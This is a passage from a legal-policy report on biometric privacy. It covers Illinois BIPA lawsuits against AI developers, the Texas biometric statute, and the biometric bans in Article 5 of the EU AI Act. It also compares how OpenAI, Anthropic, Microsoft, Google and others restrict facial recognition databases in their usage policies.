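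His reading is persuasive but not final. JD Supra's *BIPA Bellwether* notes that it relied heavily on dicta, the remarks in Cothron that were not needed to decide that case, and that the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree. The ruling binds federal courts but not state courts, and Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn analysed the decision in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The firm added that smaller damages may leave some cases below the minimum amounts for federal jurisdiction. Those cases would go to state courts, where the plaintiffs' argument could still succeed.

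Lawyers nevertheless expected the ruling to reduce settlements, according to *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (Wood, 2026). Litigation over the scans themselves continued, with a truck drivers' class action against Union Pacific moving ahead in October 2026.

### Suits against AI developers

Plaintiffs in two 2023 suits brought claims under the Act over generative AI, but neither suit produced a ruling on those claims. In Flora v. Prisma Labs, Illinois users of Lensa, an app that turned selfies into stylised portraits, alleged that it had collected their face geometry without a release. A federal judge in California sent the dispute to arbitration because the users had accepted an arbitration clause in the app's terms. In P.M. v. OpenAI, anonymous plaintiffs accused OpenAI and Microsoft of scraping personal data to train their models, and included a BIPA claim among many others. They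 withdrew the suit within three months.

A larger group of lawsuits followed in May 2026. CBS News' *Illinois lawsuits accuse tech giants of "stealing" voices of well-known journalists* reports that Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions against Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Adobe, Samsung and ElevenLabs, which makes text-to-speech software. The plaintiffs allege that the companies extracted voiceprints from their recordings to train voice models without notice or consent.

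The complaint against Google makes the unusual argument that the voiceprints are now in the parameters of Google's models, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*). If a court agreed, an order to destroy the voiceprints might require Google to retrain or withdraw a model. But the argument also gives Google a possible defence, since a model trained on thousands of hours of speech may contain nothing that corresponds to one narrator's voice. The plaintiffs' claim about collection may be easier to prove, because it depends on what Google extracted during training rather than on what remains in the model.

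The suits over Grok concern pictures that users upload themselves. *XAI Hit With Ill. Biometric Privacy Suit Over Grok Photos* (Bott, 2026) reported a proposed class action in an Illinois state court in September, and *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* (Grande, 2026) reported another in federal court in October. Scott Wilson filed a third on 12 October. *Not Just A Selfie* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, examines his complaint in detail. The complaint alleges that Grok scans face geometry whenever it rates or edits a portrait. Wilson objects to the separate representation of the face that he believes Grok derives from the photograph, not to Grok receiving the photograph.

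His evidence comes largely from Grok's own output. When users ask Grok to rate their faces, it comments on features such as the angle of the jaw and the tilt of the eyes. Wilson argues that it could not report the angle of a jaw without measuring it. This inference is weak, because a language model can describe an angle without having measured it. Some of these comments may also count as physical descriptions, which the Act excludes. His other main point is stronger. Grok can make a man look twenty years older while keeping him recognisable, so it must retain a good deal of information about his face while editing the picture. No court appears to have decided whether such information amounts to a "scan of face geometry" when a generative model is involved. National Law Review's *When AI-Generated Images Trigger Biometric Privacy Risks* cautions that using AI to process an image does not by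 itself establish a violation.

The suit against Anthropic concerns the identity checks that the company introduced in April 2026 for a small number of cases, not how Claude processes images. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* explains that users submit an identity document and a selfie to Persona, a verification company, which compares them. José Enrique Ortiz Colón alleges that Anthropic required him to upload his driving licence to recover his account and then photographed him through his device's camera. The Russian trade site Sostav relayed these allegations from the American outlet MediaPost in *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей*.

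Colón alleges that Anthropic did not tell him how long it would keep the data or when it would destroy them. *Anthropic Hit With BIPA Suit Over Facial Data Disclosures* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the case had moved to federal court in California by 17 November. Anthropic may find it harder than Grok's developer to argue that it never handled biometric data. Its privacy policy, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, lists "facial geometry templates" among the data it collects for verification. The dispute is therefore more likely to be about whether users received adequate notice.

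### The Texas law

Texas has a similar statute, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act. It requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing a fingerprint, voiceprint or record of face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent does not have to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

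The Texas attorney general sued Meta in 2022 over software that suggested names for people in Facebook photographs. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years, more than twice what Facebook had paid to settle the Illinois class action. Breaking a consent law can therefore be very expensive even when individuals cannot sue, if a public authority is willing to bring a case.

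Texas has since given AI developers more freedom than Illinois does. An amendment in force since January 2026 exempts the training of AI models unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. The legal theory behind the Illinois voice suits would face a serious obstacle there. Under the same amendment, a person has not consented to a scan merely because their picture is online, unless they posted it themselves.

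### Whether usage policies borrowed from the Act

BIPA requires consent to collect biometric data but does not ban particular uses of it. An Illinois employer with written releases from its workers could scan their faces for signs of boredom without breaching BIPA's collection rule, but a usage policy that bans emotion recognition at work would still forbid it.

The Act and the usage policies differ less on databases built from scraped photographs. Someone who copies a million faces from the internet has no practical way to get a written release from each person, so BIPA's requirement works much like a ban. That may be why the Act and the policies appear related, even though the Act would allow the same database if everyone in it had signed a release.

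The policy phrases closest to the Act forbid an activity only when it happens "without permission" or without the person's "consent". Like BIPA, they depend on whether the person agreed. But consent is also one of the lawful bases in the GDPR and a requirement in Texas, and a drafter could have used the word without consulting any statute. More distinctive language, such as "written release" or "scan of hand or face geometry", would be better evidence of borrowing from BIPA.

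Developers have reason to know the Act, since Google and Meta paid large sums under it before they published policies for generative AI. But those cases concerned the companies' own handling of faces, and a company would naturally respond to such a suit by changing a product or a privacy notice. Restricting customers does not make up for a developer's own failure to obtain a release. Without a statement from a developer that it drew on BIPA, the shared vocabulary and the history of litigation make influence plausible but do not prove it.

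Google's policy does not name the Act but has a clearer connection with it. The policy lists using biometrics without legally required consent as an example of violating other people's rights. In Illinois, BIPA requires private companies to get consent to scan faces. A customer who fails to obtain the written release could therefore breach both the statute and Google's policy.

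## How the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices works

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most systems face few duties or none, while "high-risk" systems must meet detailed requirements. Article 5, the strictest part of the law, bans certain practices. None of its biometric bans has an exception for consent, whereas Illinois allows a company to scan faces once it has a written release.

The 2024 version of Article 5 contains eight bans. Four concern biometrics: building face databases by untargeted scraping (Article 5(1)(e)), inferring emotions at work or in education (5(1)(f)), categorising people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion (5(1)(g)), and real-time remote biometric identification in public for law enforcement (5(1)(h)). The other four cover harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and predicting crime solely from someone's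 profile or personality.

The Act bans practices rather than technologies. An employer may not use software that reads emotions from faces to check whether staff are bored, but a market research company may use the same software on volunteers watching advertisements. The software would normally count as high-risk in the second case.

### The acts that Article 5 covers

Seven of the eight bans cover placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it. The eighth, on real-time remote biometric identification, covers only use. A company can therefore sell such a system in the EU, although police may use it only in narrow circumstances.

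Placing an AI system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) includes access through an API, a cloud service or a download. A developer in San Francisco therefore places its chatbot on the EU market when it opens the service to customers in Lisbon.

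"Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one's own system in the EU. The Commission interprets this to include systems an organisation develops in-house. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, objects that this interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Act's exclusion of development work before a system enters service. The two rules are compatible if development stays outside the Act until the organisation uses the system for real work, but the think tank is right that the Commission should clarify the point.

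The Act does not define "use". The Commission reads the term broadly, to include building a system into another product and any misuse that amounts to a banned practice, even if the provider could not have foreseen the misuse.

### Whom the Act binds, and where

Article 5 mainly concerns providers and deployers. If an insurer in Munich uses OpenAI's API to build a tool that rates its employees' moods from video calls, OpenAI is the provider of the system behind the API. The insurer is a deployer because it decided to use that system, and may also be the provider of the new tool because it built the tool for its own use. An employee who runs the tool on the insurer's instructions is neither a provider nor a deployer.

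The Act can apply to companies with no office in the EU. Article 2 covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. This last rule would cover a call centre in Manila that uses AI to rate the emotions of Belgian employees for a manager in Brussels. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the article.

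Whether Article 5 applies depends on where companies sell, deploy or use a system, whereas the GDPR can also apply to a foreign company that monitors people in the EU. A company in Clearview's position may therefore escape Article 5's ban on scraping if it scrapes Europeans' photographs but serves only American police, though it may still break the GDPR.

Ireland and Denmark can decline some of the rules on law enforcement under opt-outs in the EU treaties.

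### National security, research and private use

The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers any type of organisation, so a private contractor that runs real-time face recognition for an intelligence agency is also exempt. Police work is not exempt, and a company that sells one system for both intelligence and policing must comply with the Act. If an army lends an exempt system to the police, the police must ensure that their use of it complies.

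The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. Neither exclusion gives companies a general right to experiment on the public. The Commission gives the example of a town that recruits volunteers to test face recognition in its streets during carnival. Because the test takes place in real-world conditions, the town must follow the Act's rules or use one of the Act's special testing regimes.

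People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers. The Commission applies this to someone who uses face recognition at their front door, even if they later have to give footage to the police. It does not treat crime as a personal activity, and it counts freelancers and journalists as professionals. A hobbyist who scrapes thousands of faces to build a private search engine may therefore fall outside Article 5. They could still breach a usage policy, because a contract can bind private users.

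Open-source developers have an exemption from much of the Act, but not from Article 5.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Authorities could not impose fines for another six months, until 2 August 2025. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that comes to:

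0.07 × €10,000,000,000 = €700,000,000

For companies with turnover above €500 million, the percentage of turnover sets the maximum fine. A larger maximum would probably have made little difference to Clearview, but it matters to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic because they have European customers to lose.

The Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Conduct that falls just outside a ban may still be illegal under the GDPR or employment law.

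National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, enforce Article 5. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. In France, the CNIL supervises all four biometric bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A bill Ireland published in February 2026 would divide the work among several bodies, with the Workplace Relations Commission enforcing the ban on emotion recognition at work.

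About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement under Article 5. It is unconfirmed whether any has done so since. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities, so the lack of announced enforcement is weak evidence of how well companies comply.

### What the Commission expects of AI developers

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), expects courts and regulators to find them persuasive. A developer therefore takes a risk by ignoring them.

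The Commission applies Article 5 to general-purpose systems, although the article does not mention them. It says providers must not market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way, and should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The Commission writes that in contracts with deployers, including terms of use, providers are "also expected to exclude use of their AI system for prohibited practices". It also wants them to give deployers appropriate instructions.

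Article 5 most clearly influences the wording of usage policies through the Commission's advice that developers write the bans into their terms. A developer with customers in many countries may find it simpler to apply the same terms to all of them, which could explain why an American company's policy would restrict a customer in Brazil in language from an EU law.

The Commission considers terms of use especially important for bans that depend on a system's specific purpose, which include all four biometric bans. The developer of a model that can describe a facial expression may not know whether the customer is a film studio or an employer, and can't easily tell whether an employer has a medical or safety reason that would make the use legal. In such cases, the Commission accepts that providers may have to rely mainly on instructions and restrictions.

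In this example, a provider that cannot see how customers use emotion recognition "may nevertheless explicitly exclude such prohibited use in their terms of use". The word "may" suggests that this is optional, whereas the general passage states an expectation. The general passage probably carries more weight because the example only illustrates it, but neither specifies the wording developers should use.

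A clause in the terms of use does not settle whether the provider or the deployer has complied with Article 5. An employer that infers its workers' emotions can violate Article 5 whether or not the provider's terms forbid it. The Commission expects providers to act if they learn that a particular customer is misusing the system. Where appropriate, they may also need to monitor compliance, although they should not subject their customers to general monitoring. Deployers should not bypass a provider's safeguards.

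The argument for provider duties is weakest for real-time remote biometric identification, because the Commission derives those duties mainly from the bans on placing systems on the market and putting them into service, and Article 5(1)(h) bans only use. The Commission still counts this practice among those where terms of use matter.

The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the Commission discusses general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. A company that releases only a model's weights may therefore have a different legal position from one that operates a chatbot. The Commission's advice about terms of use applies less clearly to a licence for model weights.

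### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 5 to add bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, and neither concerns biometric identification. The law firm Abreu Advogados notes in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* that the other bans were already in force.

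Under the two new bans, a provider may not market a system if the banned material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, lists "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, along with training models to refuse requests and filtering their output. The biometric bans have no equivalent passage, so the case for including them in terms of use still depends on the Commission's guidelines.

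The Omnibus also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Many biometric systems that fall just outside the bans are high-risk. A company that uses emotion recognition on its customers, for example, may for now face stricter requirements under its AI developer's usage policy than under the AI Act.

### Evidence that the policies follow the Act

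The table sets the main dates of the law beside the changes to two usage policies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | The European Parliament votes for the AI Act |
| 10 May 2024 | Anthropic announces new biometric restrictions |
| 6 June 2024 | Anthropic's restrictions take effect |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| 29 January 2025 | OpenAI updates its policy to reflect "applicable laws" |
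| 2 February 2025 | Article 5 takes effect |
| 4 February 2025 | The Commission publishes its guidelines |

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. Its help page *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists all eight original bans and tells customers "you should not use any of OpenAI's services to engage in them". The page says that OpenAI's usage policies and other terms explain this further, and it refers readers to the Commission's guidance. OpenAI has therefore publicly connected its policy with Article 5, and the page does what the Commission expects of providers. However, the page does not state that OpenAI wrote any particular clause because of the Act.

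OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 January 2025, four days before Article 5 took effect, to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. The changes were to its "Universal Policies", a category introduced a year earlier, according to Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. OpenAI did not name the laws, and the plural leaves room for others, but Article 5 fits the date better than any other explanation. The Commission's published guidelines cannot have prompted the update, because they appeared six days later. However, the Commission had consulted AI providers while drafting them, and OpenAI could also read Article 5 for itself.

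The wording of OpenAI's current policy is also strong evidence that the company borrowed from the AI Act. The policy has a counterpart to each of the Act's eight original bans. It uses the phrase "real-time remote biometric identification", which the Act defines and which a drafter would be unlikely to invent independently. Its clause on emotions covers the same two settings as the Act and makes the same exceptions, for medical and safety reasons. But OpenAI reorganised the policy in October 2025, so it is impossible to tell from the current text which clauses the company added that January. OpenAI also left out some of the Act's qualifications, which suggests that it adapted the list rather than copying it.

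Timing alone does not show that the Act prompted a change to a usage policy. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a revision, effective 20 November, that clarifies protections for children. That date is 12 days before the new EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material takes effect. OpenAI did not mention the Act in the announcement, and none of the changes it listed concerns the biometric clauses.

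The evidence is weaker for Anthropic. In *Updating our Usage Policy*, Anthropic (2024) named "an evolving landscape of laws and regulations" among the factors it considers when revising its policy, along with the practical uses of its models and improvements in its tools for detecting misuse. The same update also changed its rules on elections, services for minors and government censorship, so the remark about laws may not refer to biometrics.

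Anthropic announced its new policy about two months after Parliament approved the Act, when the substance of the bans was public. It said the policy would explicitly forbid customers to analyse biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religious beliefs, both of which appear in Article 5(1)(g). It also added clauses against building recognition systems and against techniques for inferring emotions in settings such as interrogation. Article 5(1)(f) covers only workplaces and education, so Anthropic either took the interrogation example from another source or chose it itself. Its ban on gathering information to track people or report on their identity predates this update.

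## Clauses on facial recognition databases

The EU AI Act and OpenAI's usage policy both restrict facial recognition databases. The restriction in Article 5(1)(e) of the Act depends on how the photographs were gathered, while OpenAI's depends on whether the people in them consented. Microsoft's policy repeats the Act's test almost word for word. Anthropic's restricts the collection of biometric data but doesn't mention databases.

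### What Article 5(1)(e) bans

The article bans AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply.

First, the ban applies only if someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so scraping that involves no AI falls outside it. A simple script that downloads every picture from a list of web pages follows fixed instructions, so it may fall outside the ban even if it collects a million faces. A scraper that uses a neural network to pick out images containing faces is much closer to what the Commission has in mind. Anyone assembling a useful face database will probably run face detection at some stage, but the guidelines do not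 settle whether detection after the download counts as part of the scraping.

Second, the system must create or expand a facial recognition database. The Commission defines a database as any collection of data organised so that a computer can search it quickly. It may be temporary or spread over several places. The owner need not have built it for face recognition, as long as it can serve that purpose.

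The third condition is that the scraping must be untargeted. The Commission compares such scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible without looking for any particular person or group. A crawler that obeys websites' robots.txt files is still untargeted. A company also cannot avoid the ban by scraping one group at a time, such as nurses in January, teachers in February and footballers in March, if the result is functionally the same as an untargeted scrape. If a system mixes targeted and untargeted searches, the untargeted part is illegal.

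Finally, the images must come from the internet or from CCTV cameras in places such as airports, streets and parks. The Commission adds that people do not agree to appear in a face database by posting their own pictures on social media.

The guidelines illustrate the ban with an unnamed company that collects faces from sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Venmo. The company's methods closely match Clearview's.

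### What falls outside the ban

Article 5(1)(e) does not cover targeted scraping. The Commission's examples are a search for one specific criminal and a crawler that looks for victims in the advertisements that human traffickers post on social media.

The Commission also treats a search that starts from one person's photograph and looks for matches online as targeted, and doubts that the matches would form a database. The law firm Freshfields lists such searches as permitted in its *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025). They may still breach data protection law. A website that returns matches within seconds must have indexed millions of faces beforehand, and building that index could be untargeted scraping. The Commission's example makes most sense for a tool that searches the web afresh each time.

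The ban covers only faces. A company that scrapes a million voices from podcasts does not breach it, but might face a claim in Illinois over voiceprints.

Developers of image generators may also collect large numbers of faces, provided that their models generate pictures of fictitious people. More generally, the Commission excludes face datasets that companies use to train or test AI models without identifying anyone. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that a database need only be capable of face recognition to fall under the ban, because an engineer could use free software to turn almost any folder of named portraits into a searchable database in an afternoon. Most likely, the ban does not cover a training set until someone organises it so that a new face can be matched against it, but the guidelines do not include this distinction.

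The ban, which took effect in February 2025, also does not cover databases that existed before then, unless their owners expand them through further AI-enabled untargeted scraping. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible gap because the article does not seem to stop police from using an older scraped database. The Forum also says it is unclear whether police in the EU may use a database built outside the EU.

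Data protection law still applies, which reduces the effect of these exclusions. The Commission holds that no legal basis under the GDPR can justify untargeted scraping for a face recognition database. The think tank points out that someone collecting faces for an image generator may also have to deal with copyright in the photographs.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording

OpenAI prohibits customers from using its services for "facial recognition databases without data subject consent". It used the same words in its 2025 policy, before the November 2026 revision.

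OpenAI's clause on facial recognition databases has no verb such as "create" or "expand", so it could cover a customer who asks ChatGPT to correct the name labels in an existing face database or write a search page for it. Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act would not apply to either task, because neither adds scraped faces. OpenAI's clause also omits the Act's conditions about scraping and the source of the images.

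OpenAI's help page on the EU AI Act's bans also lists untargeted scraping, so customers in the EU have to follow both the Act's rule and OpenAI's own rule on facial recognition databases.

In its main provision, Anthropic forbids customers to "misuse, collect, solicit, or gain access without permission to private information", and its examples include "biometric or neural data (including facial recognition)". Facial recognition is an activity, not a kind of data, so Anthropic presumably means data such as face templates.

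On a strict reading, "without permission" applies only to gaining access, so Anthropic would forbid collecting biometric data even from people who agree. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend this, because the same sentence covers health data, and a clinic could then not use Claude to record what its patients chose to tell it.

Three other provisions could apply to someone building a face database with Claude:

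- Customers may not build or improve tools designed for the surveillance that Anthropic prohibits, which includes using facial recognition to track people without their consent.
- They may not combine personal data from several sources into profiles for sale without the individuals' awareness and agreement, if this furthers another prohibited use.
- They may not circumvent the terms of other platforms. A scraper that ignores a social network's ban on automated copying could breach this rule whatever the people in the photographs think about it.

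Anthropic's policy therefore covers most of the conduct in Article 5(1)(e), and much else, without using the Act's terms. This also makes the policy harder to apply, because a customer has to combine several provisions to find out whether a particular database is allowed.

### The other developers

Microsoft forbids customers to use its AI services to create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV footage. This clause almost certainly comes from the EU AI Act, whose wording is nearly identical. Microsoft doesn't mention the clause specifically, but it says it designed its code of conduct to "better align with emerging AI regulations (e.g., EU AI Act)". No other developer's database clause is as clearly derived from the Act.

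Microsoft also applies the rule to customers outside Europe. A separate clause bars customers from identifying or verifying people by their faces unless Microsoft has approved them for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. Without that approval, a customer can't use Microsoft's services to match faces against a database, even one built from lawfully obtained photographs.

Google's policy has no clause on face databases. It lists using biometrics "without legally-required consent" as an example of a prohibited use, so whether a database complies can depend on local law. The same database could breach the policy in Chicago and comply with it in a state that does not require consent. The policy also forbids violations of applicable law in general, so a customer who breaches Article 5(1)(e) in the EU would also breach it.

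Mistral's rules deal with privacy in more general terms. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, customers may not generate content that invades other people's privacy, for example by using someone's likeness or voice without prior consent. This rule concerns what a model produces and would not obviously apply to a program that stores face templates. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* also bar customers from making a database of third-party content that its web-search feature displays. That could stop someone from saving faces from the search results, but the ban covers all third-party content displayed there and applies even if the people pictured consent.

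Meta may have moved away from the Act's language. The blog Somantix Ledger reported that Meta had cut the list of prohibited activities in its global terms for the Meta AI chatbot from 14 to 8, and that one of the deleted items banned untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build face recognition databases. The claim rests on this single secondary report, and Meta's reasons are unknown. The deletion would not make such scraping legal in the EU. It is unconfirmed whether Meta's separate policy for its downloadable Llama models, or xAI's acceptable use policy, restricts face databases.

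### Why scraping and consent give different answers

The two tests give the same result for a company that copies faces from across the web, because it cannot ask millions of strangers for permission. They give different results when a company gets its photographs in some other way.

Suppose a gym photographs new members for their membership cards and later computes a face template from each picture without telling them. Article 5(1)(e) does not apply, because the gym took the photographs itself. OpenAI's clause forbids a database of these templates, because the members did not agree to face recognition.

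A database could also comply with OpenAI's clause but breach the Act, though this is rare. For example, a social network could ask every user to agree to face indexing and then run an AI crawler over all their public profiles. The network might still breach the Act, because consent is not among the Commission's four conditions. It would comply with OpenAI's clause only if everyone in the pictures had agreed, including friends in the background without accounts.

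Some summaries of the Act blur this distinction. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of companies that collect millions of social media photographs "without user consent to train facial recognition models". The Act's article does not mention consent, and the Commission excludes training datasets in which nobody is identified. The guidelines may have added to the confusion by stating that posting a picture is not consent, which could suggest that genuine consent would change the result.

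EU lawmakers wrote consent into Article 5 of the AI Act where they wanted it to matter. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that the new ban on AI-generated intimate images covers images that lack the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Article 5(1)(e), which covers facial recognition databases, doesn't mention consent.

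OpenAI's consent test is closer to data protection law than to Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act. "Data subject" is a European term, and an American drafter working only from the Illinois statute would have had no reason to use it. OpenAI may have taken the topic of face databases from the AI Act and the consent test from the GDPR, but it has not explained the clause.

The GDPR allows some processing of biometric data without consent, for instance where a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, whereas OpenAI's clause mentions no alternative to consent. Illinois law, like OpenAI's clause, requires a person's consent to a face scan, but it specifies a written release, while OpenAI does not say what form consent must take.

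### Five databases compared

The table applies Article 5(1)(e) and the two policies to five projects. In each one, a private company with no special agreement uses a general-purpose model to help with the work. One company buys arrest photographs directly from the police forces that took them.

| Project | Article 5(1)(e) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces from the whole web into a searchable database | Banned, if an AI system does the scraping | Forbidden | Forbidden |
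| Scraping photographs of one named suspect | Not banned, because the search is targeted | Unclear under the database clause; other privacy rules may forbid it | Forbidden without the suspect's consent |
| Buying a set of arrest photographs and making it searchable by face | Not banned, because nobody scraped the images | Forbidden without the consent of the people pictured | Probably forbidden |
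| Scanning employees' faces for door access, with signed consent | Not banned | Allowed, if the consent is valid | Allowed, if the consent is valid |
| Collecting faces only to train an image generator | Not banned, if the generated people are fictitious | Database clause does not apply | Unclear |

Photographs of a single suspect are a hard case under OpenAI's clause because the company does not define a database. A folder with 30 pictures of one man may not count as one. But OpenAI also forbids customers to compile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation, and a file on a suspect could easily contain such information. Anthropic's position is simpler, since a suspect is unlikely to agree to the collection of his biometric data and the company separately restricts facial recognition in investigations.

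The law and the policies differ most on the arrest photographs. A buyer could acquire a million faces without breaching Article 5(1)(e), but OpenAI would require the consent of everyone pictured, many of whom the police may have released without charge. The purchase could breach the Act if the seller had scraped the pictures from websites. The guidelines do not discuss buyers, but a company that orders an untargeted scrape from a contractor would have a weak argument that it did not expand its database through scraping.

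Microsoft has stricter rules than OpenAI or Anthropic for a door system that verifies employees by their faces. A customer that uses Microsoft's AI services for this kind of verification needs Microsoft's approval as well as the employees' signed consent. In Europe the consent must also be freely given, which it may not be if employees would lose their jobs by refusing.

How Anthropic's policy treats the image generator depends on whether an ordinary photograph counts as biometric data, a term Anthropic does not define. Illinois law doesn't count the photograph itself, but it does count a scan of the face in it. If photographs count under Anthropic's policy, a developer would need permission to assemble a training set, even though nobody could use the finished model to identify the people photographed.

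OpenAI could still object to the same project on grounds unrelated to its clause on face databases. Its November 2026 policy forbids customers to use its models to select or filter training data for models that would substitute for its own. A company that used ChatGPT to sort the faces for a competing image generator could therefore breach the policy.

### Whose consent counts, and how a customer could prove it

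OpenAI's clause requires consent from the data subject, who is the person in the picture. Permission from the photographer or the website is not enough. OpenAI does not specify who may consent for a small child. A historian who wanted to match soldiers' faces across First World War photographs could not get consent, because the soldiers are dead. They may not count as data subjects, since the GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, but it is unclear whether OpenAI meant to adopt that limit when it used the GDPR's term.

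Anthropic's word "permission" is less specific about who must agree. The same sentence covers confidential business data, for which permission would naturally come from the company that holds the data. If this also applied to biometric data, a police force could let a buyer use its arrest photographs. Anthropic could have been more precise, since it refers elsewhere in the policy to "that person's consent" and to individuals' "awareness and agreement". The better reading is still that the person scanned must agree, because the sentence is under a heading about privacy and identity rights. The rule against building surveillance tools would also prohibit many of the databases that the looser reading allows.

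None of these developers specifies in its policy what evidence of consent a customer must keep for a face database. An employer with 200 staff can keep a signed form from each of them, but a company that inherits a database of 10 million faces may have only the previous owner's assurance that everyone agreed. OpenAI's clause does not specify whether one missing consent puts the whole database in breach or only requires the customer to delete that person's template. It also does not cover people who later withdraw consent.

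Consent to one purpose does not imply consent to another. An employee who signed a form for door access has not clearly agreed to let her employer search for her face in protest photos. A cautious customer would record the purpose alongside the signature, as the Illinois statute in effect requires, even though OpenAI and Anthropic do not state this explicitly.

### Whether writing a scraper counts

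A user might use ChatGPT only to write the code for a scraper, then run it elsewhere. Whether this breaches OpenAI's policy depends on what counts as using the services "for" a face database.

On a narrow reading, the clause applies only if the service itself handles the faces, for example by sorting uploaded photographs. On a broader reading, it also applies if the user asked for code in order to build the database. The broader reading is more convincing because the user still obtained the code for the database, even if the service doesn't build it. It would also be odd to forbid a minor task like labelling photographs but allow a user to obtain the entire program that collects them.

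Microsoft bars customers from using its services "to create or expand" a facial recognition database, which seems to include writing the software for one. Anthropic's policy is clearer on this point when the database is for surveillance, because it expressly forbids customers to build or improve surveillance tools.

The AI Act is less likely to apply to the code. Its ban covers AI systems that create or expand databases through scraping, and a chatbot that writes a script has not scraped anything. The Commission also says the ban applies to scraping tools that companies sell or put into service for this specific purpose, which does not describe a general coding assistant. But if the scraper contains a neural network that finds faces, whoever runs it may be using a prohibited AI system. An agent that browses the web and saves the faces itself is also much more likely to fall under the ban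 than a model that only writes code.

The broader reading is hard to enforce because the same program can download photos of faces or of birds, so a user who breaches the policy may send exactly the same request as one who does not. The developer would usually need other evidence, such as earlier messages or the names of the target websites, to tell these users apart.

### The effect on research

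A broad restriction can also cover work that protects people from face recognition. Researchers who want to know whether a system misidentifies dark-skinned women more often than light-skinned men need many labelled photographs of both. If they take them from public websites, they may not have the consent of anyone pictured.

The Act allows such researchers to do some work, because the Commission excludes test datasets in which nobody is identified. However, testing whether software finds the right name may itself involve identification. OpenAI's clause is more likely to stop them, since a labelled test set that a computer can search by face closely resembles a facial recognition database. OpenAI says it may grant exceptions to specific partners for beneficial uses, which helps a university with a contact at the company more than a doctoral student working alone.

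The surveillance section of Anthropic's policy exempts authorised security research, journalism and "aggregated or anonymized analysis", provided that they do not serve a prohibited purpose. These exemptions apply only to that section. The ban on collecting biometric data without permission is in the privacy section, which has no equivalent list. A researcher could therefore be exempt from the surveillance rules and still breach the ban on collecting biometric data. Anthropic probably did not intend this, and could fix it by extending the exemptions to the privacy section.

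Google is more flexible. It says it may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, but researchers cannot be sure in advance that it will agree. Microsoft's database clause would not affect a test set that came from volunteers, but its approval requirement could still prevent researchers from using its services to test whether the software recognises them.

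The case for a broad clause is that researchers' databases can stay in use after the research ends. A test set that a university publishes for a study of errors is just as useful to someone who wants to identify strangers, and the people in it cannot withdraw the copies. Requiring consent gives them a say before their photographs are published. A research exemption would address much of this risk without blocking the study if it required the team to keep the photographs private and delete the templates afterwards.

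## Clauses on identifying and tracking people

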